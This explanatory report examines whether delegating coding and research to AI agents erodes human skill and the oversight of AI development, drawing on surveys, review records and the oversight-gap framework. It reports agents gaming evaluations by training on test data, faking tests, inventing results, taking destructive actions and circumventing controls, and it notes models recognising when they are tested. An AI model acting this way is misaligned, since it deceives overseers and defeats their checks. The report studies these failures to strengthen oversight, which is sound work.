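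After adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change, the researchers found that AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The volume of code, rather than greater trust in AI-written code, seems to reduce human review, which fits the disappearing gap in Bodkin's data. Michels and colleagues cite team records in which review time rose by 441%. Such measures often include the hours that code spends waiting, so the increase may not mean that people got much more practice reading code.

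Code per engineer has grown even faster at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that publishes figures on how well its people understand what agents produce. They cite a July 2026 post by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, that places Anthropic at the third step of his scale of AI adoption. At that step, automated reviewers check the code and people handle only the exceptions. If that describes most of the company, its engineers may be reviewing a smaller share of their code than the developers in He's study, but no published count confirms it.

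### When the tools stop

Records of normal work can't show what people could do without AI. A sudden loss of the tools would reveal more, because it would affect all their users at once, including people who would never join an experiment.

Italy banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site that hosts code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They may have needed those two days to get used to working without ChatGPT, or to find a way around the ban.

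The same economists got different results from a larger sample in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used the daily output of more than 36,000 users. After Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced developers there briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban with 88,022 users and concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4% and skill acquisition by 8.4%. GitHub records contain no tests of ability, so skill acquisition must be inferred from what people worked on.

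These results are too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion about dependence on AI. They are even weaker evidence about skill decay, because ChatGPT could not carry out long coding tasks by itself and had been available for only about four months, which left developers little time to lose skills.

A much better opportunity came in September 2026, when OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models. A coding agent needs tools to edit files and run programs, so any staff who relied on those models for coding would have had to change how they worked. Unlike the Italian developers, many of these staff had probably delegated their coding for a long time. OpenAI could have compared how long its engineers took to repair failed jobs before and during the pause. If the engineers were slow in the first week but back to their usual speed by the third, that would suggest they were rusty rather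 than that they had lost skills lastingly.

There appears to be no published measurement of how OpenAI's staff coped. The comparison would also have been flawed. Engineers could presumably still use weaker models, and they had fewer failed runs to repair because the company also paused training.

Service outages are more common and could be studied in the same way, but again no published study seems to have followed AI company staff through one. Most outages are too short to distinguish rustiness from lasting skill loss, and many engineers would do something else until the service came back.

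### Openings for beginners

These records omit people whom companies never hired. The omission is serious because, under the earlier model, a company would run short of new reviewers long before its veterans became incompetent.

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Most people would expect software development to be one of those jobs. If the gap is real and lasts, fewer people will get the kind of entry-level work that today's senior developers learned from.

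An analysis by Wu, however, found no spike in unemployment among graduates. Both findings can be true, because unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work and have none. They don't include a computer science graduate who takes a job in sales. That may be a good outcome for the graduate, but it means one fewer person learning to debug software on the job.

Remote work, rather than AI, may explain the employment gap. Jobs that AI can do tend to be done at a computer, and many of those moved out of the office. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so employers with remote teams may prefer experienced staff whether or not they use AI. Researchers could test this by comparing jobs equally exposed to AI in remote and office-based companies. If the gap appeared only in the remote companies, AI would be a poor explanation. The supply of future experts would shrink either way,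 but bringing people back to the office would help only if remote work were the cause.

In He's study, starting to use AI raised output by about 27% for developers in the lowest tier and 42% for senior engineers. If that difference is real, it gives employers a reason to hire seniors, but it was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence about employers' incentives.

None of these employment figures single out AI researchers. The leading AI companies employ too few researchers to show up in national statistics, and their total headcounts combine researchers with salespeople and beginners with veterans. An AI company's headcount could therefore grow quickly even if it hired almost nobody straight from university.

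Bodkin's data give a partial view of the people who build open-source AI. The number of active "insiders", meaning people with official status in a project, rose from 1,432 in early 2024 to 3,526 in the second quarter of 2026. The number of active projects grew at the same rate, so there were about three insiders per project in both periods. The number of people submitting code, including outsiders, grew faster, from 9,571 to 37,897. These figures show no sign that AI development is closing to newcomers. But they don't distinguish experienced programmers from students who have just joined a project, and many of the new outsiders may be submitting code that an agent wrote.

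## What engineers and AI researchers report

Only engineers can say whether they feel rusty or what a day of debugging used to teach them, because hiring figures and review logs don't show either. Anthropic has questioned its own staff, a few OpenAI researchers have described their habits in public, and academics have surveyed and interviewed programmers elsewhere. Most of these engineers and researchers report what they do, such as how often they write or read code. Far fewer say what they could still do without AI, and none had to demonstrate it.

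### Anthropic's staff in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for the study that counted messages per session. Some feared losing what they learn incidentally when they debug by hand. An agent's quick fix cuts out that learning, and an engineer may not notice the loss until a different part of the system fails.

Others weren't worried, because they thought their skills "could come back if they ever needed to". Research on relearning supports this prediction, at least for people who once had the skill, but the study didn't test it. Some staff also thought that AI helped them learn faster. This is compatible with the fear about debugging, because an engineer can learn the basics of an unfamiliar area by asking an agent questions while getting slower at tracing faults in a familiar one.

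Staff gave these answers under their own names to an employer that sells the tool, which may have discouraged complaints. Anthropic publishes a lot about the risks of AI, though, so worrying about one's skills is probably acceptable there. Staff also chose whether to take part. The biggest problem is that the answers are old, and Anthropic's models have improved a great deal since then. Claude Code launched only in February 2025, so somebody who said in August 2025 that the skills would come back had probably been delegating for about half a year, and to a much weaker agent than today's.

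Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes newer remarks from unnamed employees. One, who hadn't written code for about five months, called the change "a crazy adventure". Another felt on good days that nothing they did mattered, because everything was automated and faster than they would ever be. On days when everything broke, the same employee realized, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

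That last remark describes something closer to the problem of Bainbridge's operators, who take over a plant without a feel for its current state, than to deskilling. The remedy would be to follow the work more closely, and practicing on old bugs wouldn't help much.

Anthropic also picked these remarks for an essay about speed, so they don't show how common such feelings are. The published result of its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff doesn't show this either, because it concerns output. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

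### Researchers at OpenAI

Daniel Selsam has worked on AI for over fifteen years, almost five of them at OpenAI. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he writes that people in his field are "losing the ability and the will" to take real charge of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote more of the passage, in which he says that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code.

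Selsam mentions both ability and will but doesn't say how much of the change is due to each. He barely looks at code, but that doesn't show how well he could read it if he had to. A researcher who can still read code but no longer bothers might start again within a day after a new rule or a bad scare, while lost ability takes longer to rebuild.

Selsam's statement is mainly about safety testing. He argues that models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, so good behavior in a test is weak evidence of how they would behave if nobody could stop them. Many of his colleagues expect better models to help solve this problem. He fears that the models' advice on it may already be biased, and researchers will struggle to notice if they can no longer take charge of the work themselves. A decline in researchers' ability supports his argument, so he has some reason to describe that decline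 in strong terms. But his admission that he barely reads code is easy to believe, because it does him no credit.

In the same statement, however, Selsam says that models have sped up coding dramatically but that other things still hold research back, such as designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments and deciding what to scale up and when. People keep practicing their judgement as long as they do this work, even if they no longer write code.

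Bodkin and colleagues also quote a post by an OpenAI researcher who uses the pseudonym roon. The researcher writes that they and their colleagues have "really no choice" but to have one copy of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, read the output of another. The researcher describes this as recent and thinks that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". If that is right, most of these people stopped reading code not long ago, and few of them can have forgotten how. "No choice" also suggests that there is too much to read. Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect the volume of AI output in general to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

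Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used to type every line of code himself and didn't even use autocomplete until about a year before he was interviewed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. Now AI does experiments over a weekend that would have taken him a week to code, but he still doesn't trust it with complex design. Hvylya's *Nobody really edits code anymore* appears to cover the same interview, but its headline is much broader than Pachocki's account of his own work and is poor evidence of how thousands of people work.

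Selsam, Pachocki and probably most of the others who speak publicly learned to program long before AI could do it for them. In the model with invented numbers, such veterans were the last to fall below the standard for reviewing code. A researcher who joined in 2026 and has always used agents would be a more worrying case, but would have less to report because they have no experience of working by hand to compare with.

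### Researchers who are less worried

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gave a talk called "What will be left for us to work on?" at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. The Information reports that he told researchers not to fear for their jobs. He argued that AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs, so researchers will spend more time on hypotheses and less on running experiments, which AI can handle.

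Results that other researchers presented at the same conference make this division of labor look risky. They had leading AI models try to improve four smaller models, and the AI improved them considerably, though less than people would have. It mostly used conventional methods, as Narayanan would expect. But it sometimes cheated by training the small models on the test used to grade them, or by downloading models that others had already trained. A researcher who supplied the hypothesis and then looked only at the final score would have mistaken this for success. Catching the cheating required checking how the experiment was run, which is the part that Narayanan would leave to AI.

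Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI's head of preparedness, pointed out at the conference that AI has helped with AI research for years, for example by generating training data and summarizing earlier experiments. His examples show that automation began before 2026, but they reveal little about skill, because a researcher who reads a summary of old results can still write and debug the next experiment. Neither he nor Narayanan was replying to Selsam, and neither addressed whether researchers are getting worse at their work.

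### Programmers outside the AI companies

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional software engineers, conducted in October 2024 and April 2025. The first had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. Respondents came from 28 countries, though about four in ten of the first group lived in New Zealand. The researchers recruited largely through professional networks and included only people who were using AI assistants, so the sample leaves out anyone who had tried AI and given up on it.

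Participants rated how AI affected the time they spent on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). The table gives the averages for the 88 people whose answers the researchers could compare between the two dates.

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) | 2.48 | 2.39 |
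| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

By April 2025, 82% of all respondents said they spent less time writing code, and 2% said they spent more. On average, respondents reported almost no change in the time they spent on design and debugging.

None of the six tasks changed significantly between the two dates after correction for multiple comparisons. But the gap between the average for making code (designing, writing and refactoring) and the average for checking it (reviewing, testing and debugging) doubled from 0.26 to 0.53 points (p = 0.006). Vella and Blincoe call this a "creation-to-verification shift". The average for checking was 2.92 in April 2025, still slightly below "about the same", so engineers were not spending extra time on checking code but saving very little there and much more on making it.

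Some of the saved time probably went into work that the six categories don't cover. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. People can learn from supervising, and the unknown *a* in the earlier model is how much they learn. The questionnaires also asked about skill development, but the paper omits those answers, so it covers what engineers practice and not whether they think their skills are getting worse.

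Participants' main worry about the tools also changed. The share who ranked first maintainability, or how easily people can change the code later, rose from 3% to 19% in six months. People who worry about maintaining AI-written code presumably expect that they or their colleagues will have to understand it, though participants weren't reporting on skill itself.

Vella and Blincoe cite Stack Overflow's 2025 annual survey of developers, in which about 60% viewed AI tools favorably, down from over 70% in earlier years. More developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output than trusted it, and a majority complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". Unlike the accountants in Finland, these developers still had regular reason to check what their tools produced.

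Both surveys cover an earlier stage of the technology. In October 2024, Vella and Blincoe's participants mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. By the second questionnaire, Claude Code had been out for about two months. When the researchers asked how disappointed people would be to lose their AI tools, the answers were spread fairly evenly from little disappointment to a lot. Participants in METR's later trials were much less willing to do without AI, although they were different people.

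### Writing, reading, debugging, design and judgement

Engineers in New Zealand, Anthropic's staff and OpenAI's chief scientist all say they now write much less code by hand, and the companies' records confirm this.

Accounts conflict on how much code people still read. The engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study reviewed about as much as before, or slightly more, while Selsam and roon describe researchers who have largely stopped reading code. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of reports are a year and a half apart. A programmer can read all the code when AI writes a few functions a day, and checking takes up a larger part of the job. That is no longer possible once agents write thousands of lines overnight. If this pattern is general, engineers at other companies will also largely stop reading code as they adopt more agents. But nobody has followed the same engineers through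 both stages, and OpenAI's researchers may always have worked differently from engineers at ordinary software companies.

People say they most fear losing their debugging skills, yet in the survey they spent nearly as much time debugging as before. How they debug may still have changed. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants described pasting an error message straight into ChatGPT to get a list of possible causes. The participant still chose among the causes and tested them, but no longer had to think of them. This counts as debugging time in a survey, although it exercises less of the skill.

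The survey figures and Pachocki's caution both suggest that people still do most design work themselves. Anthropic's transcripts fit this less well, since design and planning made up a growing share of sessions in 2025. Engineers may not think of such sessions as delegating. Someone who describes a problem to an agent and picks one of its three suggestions could honestly say they designed the system, although they didn't come up with any of the options.

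None of these people say that their own research judgement has become worse. An employee quoted by Anthropic thinks that people's advantage is still "seeing the bigger picture", and Selsam and Narayanan also leave the hardest choices to people. They may well be right, but a decline in judgement would be the hardest one for people to notice in themselves. A programmer who has forgotten a command finds out within seconds, whereas a researcher who chooses the wrong experiment may not find out for months, if ever, and can usually attribute the failure to bad luck.

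### Fewer questions and fewer small tasks

Senior staff have less and less contact with beginners, though they may be well placed to see what is happening to them. Staff in Anthropic's 2025 study reported that junior colleagues brought fewer questions to senior ones. In the 2026 essay, an employee recalled that colleagues used to rely on each other for small favors, such as help getting a script running. Claude is faster and nobody owes it a favor in return, but the employee saw every request to it as a lost chance to work with another person.

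A beginner who asks Claude instead of a senior colleague may get a quicker and more patient answer, but the senior no longer hears the question. Someone who asks how to restart a failed job has often misunderstood what the job does, and an experienced colleague would notice this from the question and explain that as well. Senior engineers also learn from these questions what beginners find difficult, which helps them decide what to teach.

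*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) reports that senior engineers now direct AI to do the minor bug fixes and routine programming they used to hand to beginners, a pattern the researchers call "absorption". This was the main finding from interviews of about 50 minutes each with 14 people in South Korea. Six were software engineers with at least six years of experience, and eight were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work.

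This is an easy choice for the senior engineer, because explaining a small bug to a newcomer takes longer than having an agent fix it. Yu and Moon think such tasks also trained newcomers. They draw on Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's theory of apprenticeship, which holds that newcomers learn a trade by doing minor but real work next to experienced people and gradually taking on more important work. When a company gives the minor work to AI, newcomers can't begin learning this way.

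Students can't easily make up for this by practicing on their own. Yu and Moon report that using AI has become such a norm in university classes that it no longer feels like an individual choice. A student who does every assignment without AI presumably competes for grades with classmates who use it. They also found that seniors and juniors see the situation differently, and argue that this keeps either group from correcting it alone.

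This is a plausible account of how skill formation could fail, but a sample of 14 people from the researchers' own networks can't show how often it does. The juniors had never held these jobs and were describing what they expected, while the seniors were remembering how they had learned before AI, so nobody in the sample had spent the first years of a career working with coding agents. Yu and Moon mention a study by Feng, Yun and Wang that included employed juniors, who wavered between relying on AI too much and cautiously avoiding it. Company policy affected how much control these juniors had more than their own preferences did.

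South Korea may also be an extreme case. According to Yu and Moon, about 52% of workers there use AI for work, almost twice the American rate. Job postings in information technology fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and entry-level positions made up only 4.4% of them. Yu and Moon chose South Korea because they expected the effects to appear there early. They also concede that AI can't explain the whole decline in hiring, since American entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

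### Why people misjudge their own skill

People can easily fail to notice that they have lost a skill. Engineers who always work with AI never see themselves fail without it. Beginners also don't know what they haven't learned. Yu and Moon describe an experiment by Prather and colleagues in which novice programmers who struggled with AI tools often overestimated how well they had done. The Finnish accountants could not have reported in a survey that they had forgotten how to allocate the tax differences, because they did not know that the differences had to be allocated.

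People can also exaggerate a loss. Somebody who is only rusty after months of delegating may conclude that the skill has gone, or may remember being a better programmer than they were. A decline that a person notices may also be too small to matter. In Ebbatson's study, far more airline pilots said their manual skills had declined than examiners rated as notably weaker than their peers. The pilots who reported a decline but weren't rated as weaker weren't necessarily wrong, because the examiners were comparing them with other pilots, not with their past selves. Many had probably slipped a little and could still fly well.

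The experiments with programmers don't show which kind of mistake is more common. Developers in METR's experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In other experiments, people who had used AI knew they had learned less. But they were judging a task they had finished minutes earlier, which is much easier than judging how a skill has changed over a year.

Similar reports from many engineers are stronger evidence if each engineer reached that view independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers whose skills have slipped are one and a half times as likely to say so as engineers whose skills haven't. Starting from even odds, one such report raises the odds of a real decline to 3 to 2. Ten independent reports would raise them to 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. If all ten engineers were repeating the same alarming essay, their reports together would be little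 stronger evidence than one. This is why a wave of similar remarks on social media should change our minds less than its size suggests. Selection weakens this evidence further, because a company with thousands of employees can supply ten striking quotations whatever most of its staff think.

Anthropic, Selsam, and Vella and Blincoe all describe people who write much less code by hand. Their agreement is good evidence because they have different reasons to get it wrong. Anthropic wants to show how capable Claude is, Selsam wants to warn about models like it, and Vella and Blincoe work at a university. Only a few reports address whether people have become less able, and they disagree. Selsam thinks that researchers are losing ability, while some of Anthropic's staff thought that theirs would come back, and neither view is based on a test.

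Researchers could learn more about skill loss by surveying engineers about specific events instead of feelings. An engineer's mood is less likely to affect the answer to "When did you last repair a failed training run without AI, and how long did it take?" than the answer to "Are your skills declining?" An AI company could also check the replies against its own logs. If most of its engineers said they hadn't made such a repair in a year, the company would know that their ability to do so had gone untested, but not whether they still had it.

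## Whether loss of skill would weaken human oversight of AI development

The main reason to think AI companies will need engineers to keep their programming and design skills is oversight, which means understanding the process of AI development and using that understanding to control it. If nothing depended on those skills, a company could manage with engineers who hadn't repaired a training run by hand for a year.

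AI-written research contains errors and might one day contain sabotage. The argument is that people need skill to catch these problems, but delegating work to AI erodes that skill. As the amount of AI-written work grows, oversight would therefore weaken just as people need it most. In a 2025 study of its staff, Anthropic called this the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes skills that heavy use may erode.

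Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial plants, but a flaw in AI development can also spread into the next model, which then helps to build the one after it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such a flaw may be impossible to detect and is expensive to remove, because the company has to retrain the model. They cite cases in which agents left programs incomplete, faked tests, took destructive actions or got around system controls.

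### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs (*oversight demand*) and how much it gets (*oversight achieved*). *Oversight capacity* is the ability to achieve oversight, and it includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools.

A company can have the capacity for oversight but do little of it, for example if it has excellent reviewers but merges code unread to save time. Skill loss reduces that capacity. The OpenAI researchers who say they no longer read code are describing a drop in actual oversight, whether or not they could still review the code well.

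Chan and colleagues list ways in which automation could move the gap in either direction.

| | Could narrow the gap | Could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and oversight achieved | Researchers have more time for checking; agents leave detailed logs; companies can monitor agents constantly, which people would not accept; AI helps to build better oversight tools | Researchers lose hands-on knowledge of the code; companies employ fewer of them; results become harder to understand; fast progress leads to careless decisions |
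| Demand | Agents may make fewer errors than people | Agents may make more errors; there is more work to check; each decision may matter more |

Loss of skill is only one entry in this table, so the gap could widen even if a company's engineers kept all their skills, or narrow even if they lost some. Chan and colleagues worry specifically about losing the "ground-level understanding of systems and codebases" that people need to spot errors. An engineer can remain a very good programmer but lose that understanding within weeks because agents have rewritten the codebase.

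The framework has no numbers yet. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They also acknowledge that researchers may spend the time they save on making AI more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight instead of the capacity for it.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that oversight becomes meaningless once people understand too little. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin's group proposed a "cognitive integrity threshold", a critical level of understanding that people can fall below as automation increases. Lin and colleagues would periodically test people's understanding without AI help and have institutions act if it was too low.

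To illustrate what "empty" could mean, suppose that 5% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault and that a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| Faulty changes the reviewer rejects | Faulty share of the changes that pass |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the reviewer rejects sound and faulty changes equally often, so an approved change is no more likely to be sound than an unreviewed one. The company would do just as well by rejecting one change in ten at random.

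But the decline to that row is gradual. Each loss of understanding lets a few more faults through, and the company has to decide how many it can tolerate. It should presumably tolerate fewer in the code that restricts what agents can do than in a script that draws charts. Oversight could drop sharply if some knowledge is all-or-nothing, since a reviewer who doesn't know that training jobs restart can't notice any fault in how they restart. Still, Lin and colleagues assume the threshold and don't appear to have measured it. It makes more sense as a pass mark that somebody has to choose, like the one in a driving test, than as a natural boundary.

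### When reviewers run out of time

Oversight can also fail when engineers keep their skills but have too much code to review. An engineer who reviews code for one hour a day has 18 seconds for each line if there are 200 lines, but only 2.25 seconds if there are 1,600. Anthropic reported the same eightfold increase for its typical engineer. Reviewing all 1,600 lines at 18 seconds each would take eight hours a day.

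In practice, most people would read some of the code properly and skip the rest. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found about two-thirds of the errors in short pieces of unfamiliar code. An engineer who finds errors at that rate but reads only one line in eight catches about 8% of all errors, if the errors are spread evenly. An engineer who still reads everything but has become a third worse at finding errors catches about 45%. On these numbers, the extra volume of code weakens oversight far more than the loss of skill does.

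Skill does help people cope with volume, though. An experienced engineer knows that the code for loading data and restarting jobs deserves more attention than the code for plotting results. If half of the serious errors are in the riskiest eighth of the code and the engineer knows which eighth that is, the share of serious errors caught rises from 8% to a third. An engineer who can no longer tell where errors are likely may do no better than choosing lines at random. So losing skill may matter more when there is too much code to read.

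In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a similar point about AI agents in general. They argue that putting a human in the loop only solves anything if that person can "independently see into the loop". Watching an agent in real time can help people spot mistakes early, but they often can't keep up. Developers of agents mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter.

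### What it took to reject two AI-written papers

Catching errors seems to take skill, but it matters which skill. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide some of the best evidence, although they set out to test agents, not reviewers. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to processors for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed what the agents had written.

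The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed one paper, on whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers directly. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the other, which called for an alarm that goes off when new data reduce the accuracy of a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The table lists some of the faults they found. The second column is an inference from their reviews.

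| Fault | What a reviewer needs to know to see it |
|---|---|
| After a few warning signals failed, the agent concluded that no such signal could work | What a negative result can prove |
| The agent's own alarm closely resembled one or two published methods | The literature |
| The agent wrote its own version of a rival method whose code is public | The tools other researchers use |
| The main text and the appendix described different alarms | Nothing special, but it takes close reading |
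| The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | How a measure can be circular |
| The agent picked five traits by hand, and the results did not extend to ten | How to choose a fair sample |
| The training data were small and home-made, which probably explains why the model never showed the bad behavior the agent wanted to study | How hard that behavior is to produce |

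The two reviews draw mostly on research judgement and experimental design, and neither relies on reading the agent's code. Some of the reviewers' knowledge also seems to come from having done the work. Nguyen wrote that the signals the agent tried don't work in his experience either, so he could accept those results and still reject the sweeping conclusion.

The study doesn't show how much the reviewers' skill mattered, because nobody with less skill reviewed the same papers. Africa and Nguyen had also spent months on the questions they were judging, and few supervisors at an AI company will know an agent's project that well. They knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

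The papers may also have been so bad that almost anyone would have rejected them. The agents had AI reviewers check their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same faults as Africa and Nguyen, including that six failed signals don't show that every signal would fail.

But the AI reviewer listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They mostly responded by adding caveats, when they should have started again. The human reviewers' main advantage was knowing which faults were fatal. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected anything, because neither paper deserved to pass. A repeat of one experiment with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced much the same failures. Newer models may write better papers,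 but the remaining faults would then be harder for reviewers to spot.

### Bugs that good engineers missed

Anthropic's experience with automated code review suggests that a loss of human skill might not weaken oversight. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. This reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Engineers whom Anthropic ranks "among the best in the world" at building such systems had missed all of the bugs behind those incidents.

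These engineers presumably had their skills, and the bugs still got through, which suggests that keeping people skilled is not enough.

The comparison doesn't show that Claude reviews code better than people do. Every bug in it had already escaped the engineers, so they would score zero however good they were. We would also need to know how many of the bugs that engineers did catch would have escaped Claude. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raised, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of the bugs. Even with Claude's review, two-thirds of the bugs would still have reached the public. The bugs also came from a website, where faults eventually cause visible trouble, whereas a fault in a research result may never do so.

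The figure also doesn't show how much a fall in human skill would matter once an automated reviewer is in place. Suppose engineers miss 20 bugs in every 100 and Claude catches a third of those, so about 13 get through. Then the engineers get worse and miss 40. If the extra 20 are easy bugs, Claude might catch nearly all of them, and still only about 13 would get through. If Claude catches only a third of the extra bugs, about 27 would get through. The result depends on whether people and AI miss the same bugs, and Anthropic's figure covers only the bugs that people missed.

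### Whether the need for oversight is growing

The number of errors to find can rise even as the error rate falls, because it also depends on how much work is produced. If agents produce eight times as much code and make half as many errors per line, there are four times as many errors to find. The error rate would have to fall to an eighth of its old level to keep the number constant. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, but the total number of changes tripled, so there were far more reversals.

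The stakes of these decisions are harder to measure than their volume. Chan and colleagues argue that if progress speeds up, a single decision to train the next model could bring a bigger jump in capability than it does today, which is plausible but still a prediction.

Many AI researchers take the risk seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Seventeen worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and 18 thought automated AI research makes other AI risks worse.

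According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues count only 14, using a chart in the same paper that shows who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The two figures may come from different ways of sorting the answers. Claude helped classify the answers for the charts. One of the researchers identified the themes alone, and nobody checked how closely a second person would have agreed.

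The sample isn't representative either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who find the subject important were probably more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 participants were recruited through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training program in AI safety. In sixteen interviews, participants also raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

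Loss of skill is not among the main concerns that Field and colleagues list. The researchers' worry about falling behind concerns speed, so it supports the claim that oversight may weaken but not the claim that deskilling would be the cause. A few of them described a simpler way for oversight to disappear, even if staff keep their skills. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck, after which companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

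### AI reviewers and their blind spots

The most common reply is that AI will help people oversee AI. It could do so by helping them understand the work or by checking it for them.

The evidence that AI helps people understand code better is weak so far. In the experiment described in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read pieces of code with or without generative AI, then answered four questions about each piece without it. Those who had used AI got all four right 50% of the time, compared with 58% for the others. The planned analysis showed no effect of AI on accuracy (p = 0.982). AI also made the task more demanding. People reacted 11.2% more slowly to a signal while working with AI, which the researchers used as a measure of mental load, though people did not report finding the task harder. The experiment did not test the ability to find faults, and AI might help more with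 code that is harder to follow.

When an AI reviewer reports a specific bug, an engineer can often run the program to check whether it is real. If the reviewer reports no bugs, either the code is sound or the reviewer missed something, and the engineer has no specific failure to test for.

Someone has to check the reviewer, and one way is to plant known faults and count how many the reviewer finds. Chan and colleagues propose that a company instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and record how often its oversight systems detect the sabotage. The test's quality depends on how realistic the faults are, and inventing realistic faults takes people who know how training runs go wrong. For example, staff who don't know that a restarted job can feed a model the same texts twice won't think to plant that fault.

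A second AI reviewer can check the first, but the benefit depends on whether they miss different faults. If each misses one fault in ten and their misses are unrelated, both miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between.

Kirgis and colleagues found that AI checking worked in some cases and failed in others. On five occasions a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and each time the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check, found the problem. However, the agents didn't know which reviewers to trust, and they gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts the other reviewers criticized.

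Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves that AI review is adequate. That is a sensible default for research that could produce a dangerous model, but human review doesn't meet that standard either, as the bugs on Anthropic's site show. A company has to compare the faults that people miss when they review with AI to the faults they would miss alone.

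### Judgement without coding

Another reply is that overseers need judgement but not coding skill. In their reviews, Africa and Nguyen found serious faults without going through the agents' code, which supports this view.

They could only judge what was written in the papers, though. Nguyen noticed that the main text and the appendix described different alarms, and he asked which one had produced the results. He could see the contradiction without reading the code, but somebody would have to check what the program did to settle it. If both passages had given the same wrong description, he would have had no reason to ask.

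The fault in the training-recipe example was of this kind, because it was visible only in the loading code. A company could have people with good judgement decide which results look suspicious and people who can read code investigate them. It would still need programmers, though fewer than before.

Judgement is also harder to check than code, because feedback on it comes slowly. One researcher Field and colleagues interviewed argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which research ideas are good, so a company might be unable to prove that its overseers' judgement had declined.

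### A small group of experts

Few programmers need to know how compilers work in detail, and perhaps an AI company likewise needs only a few people who can still do everything. The comparison may not hold, though, because AI research gives experts a new result to judge each time.

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days of an expert's time. If a company had 20 such experts doing nothing but two-day reviews, they could finish ten a day. If only 1% of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents were each running a six-day research project alone, 50 projects would finish every day, and the experts could review a fifth of them. The staffing figures are invented, but more productive agents would make the shortage worse.

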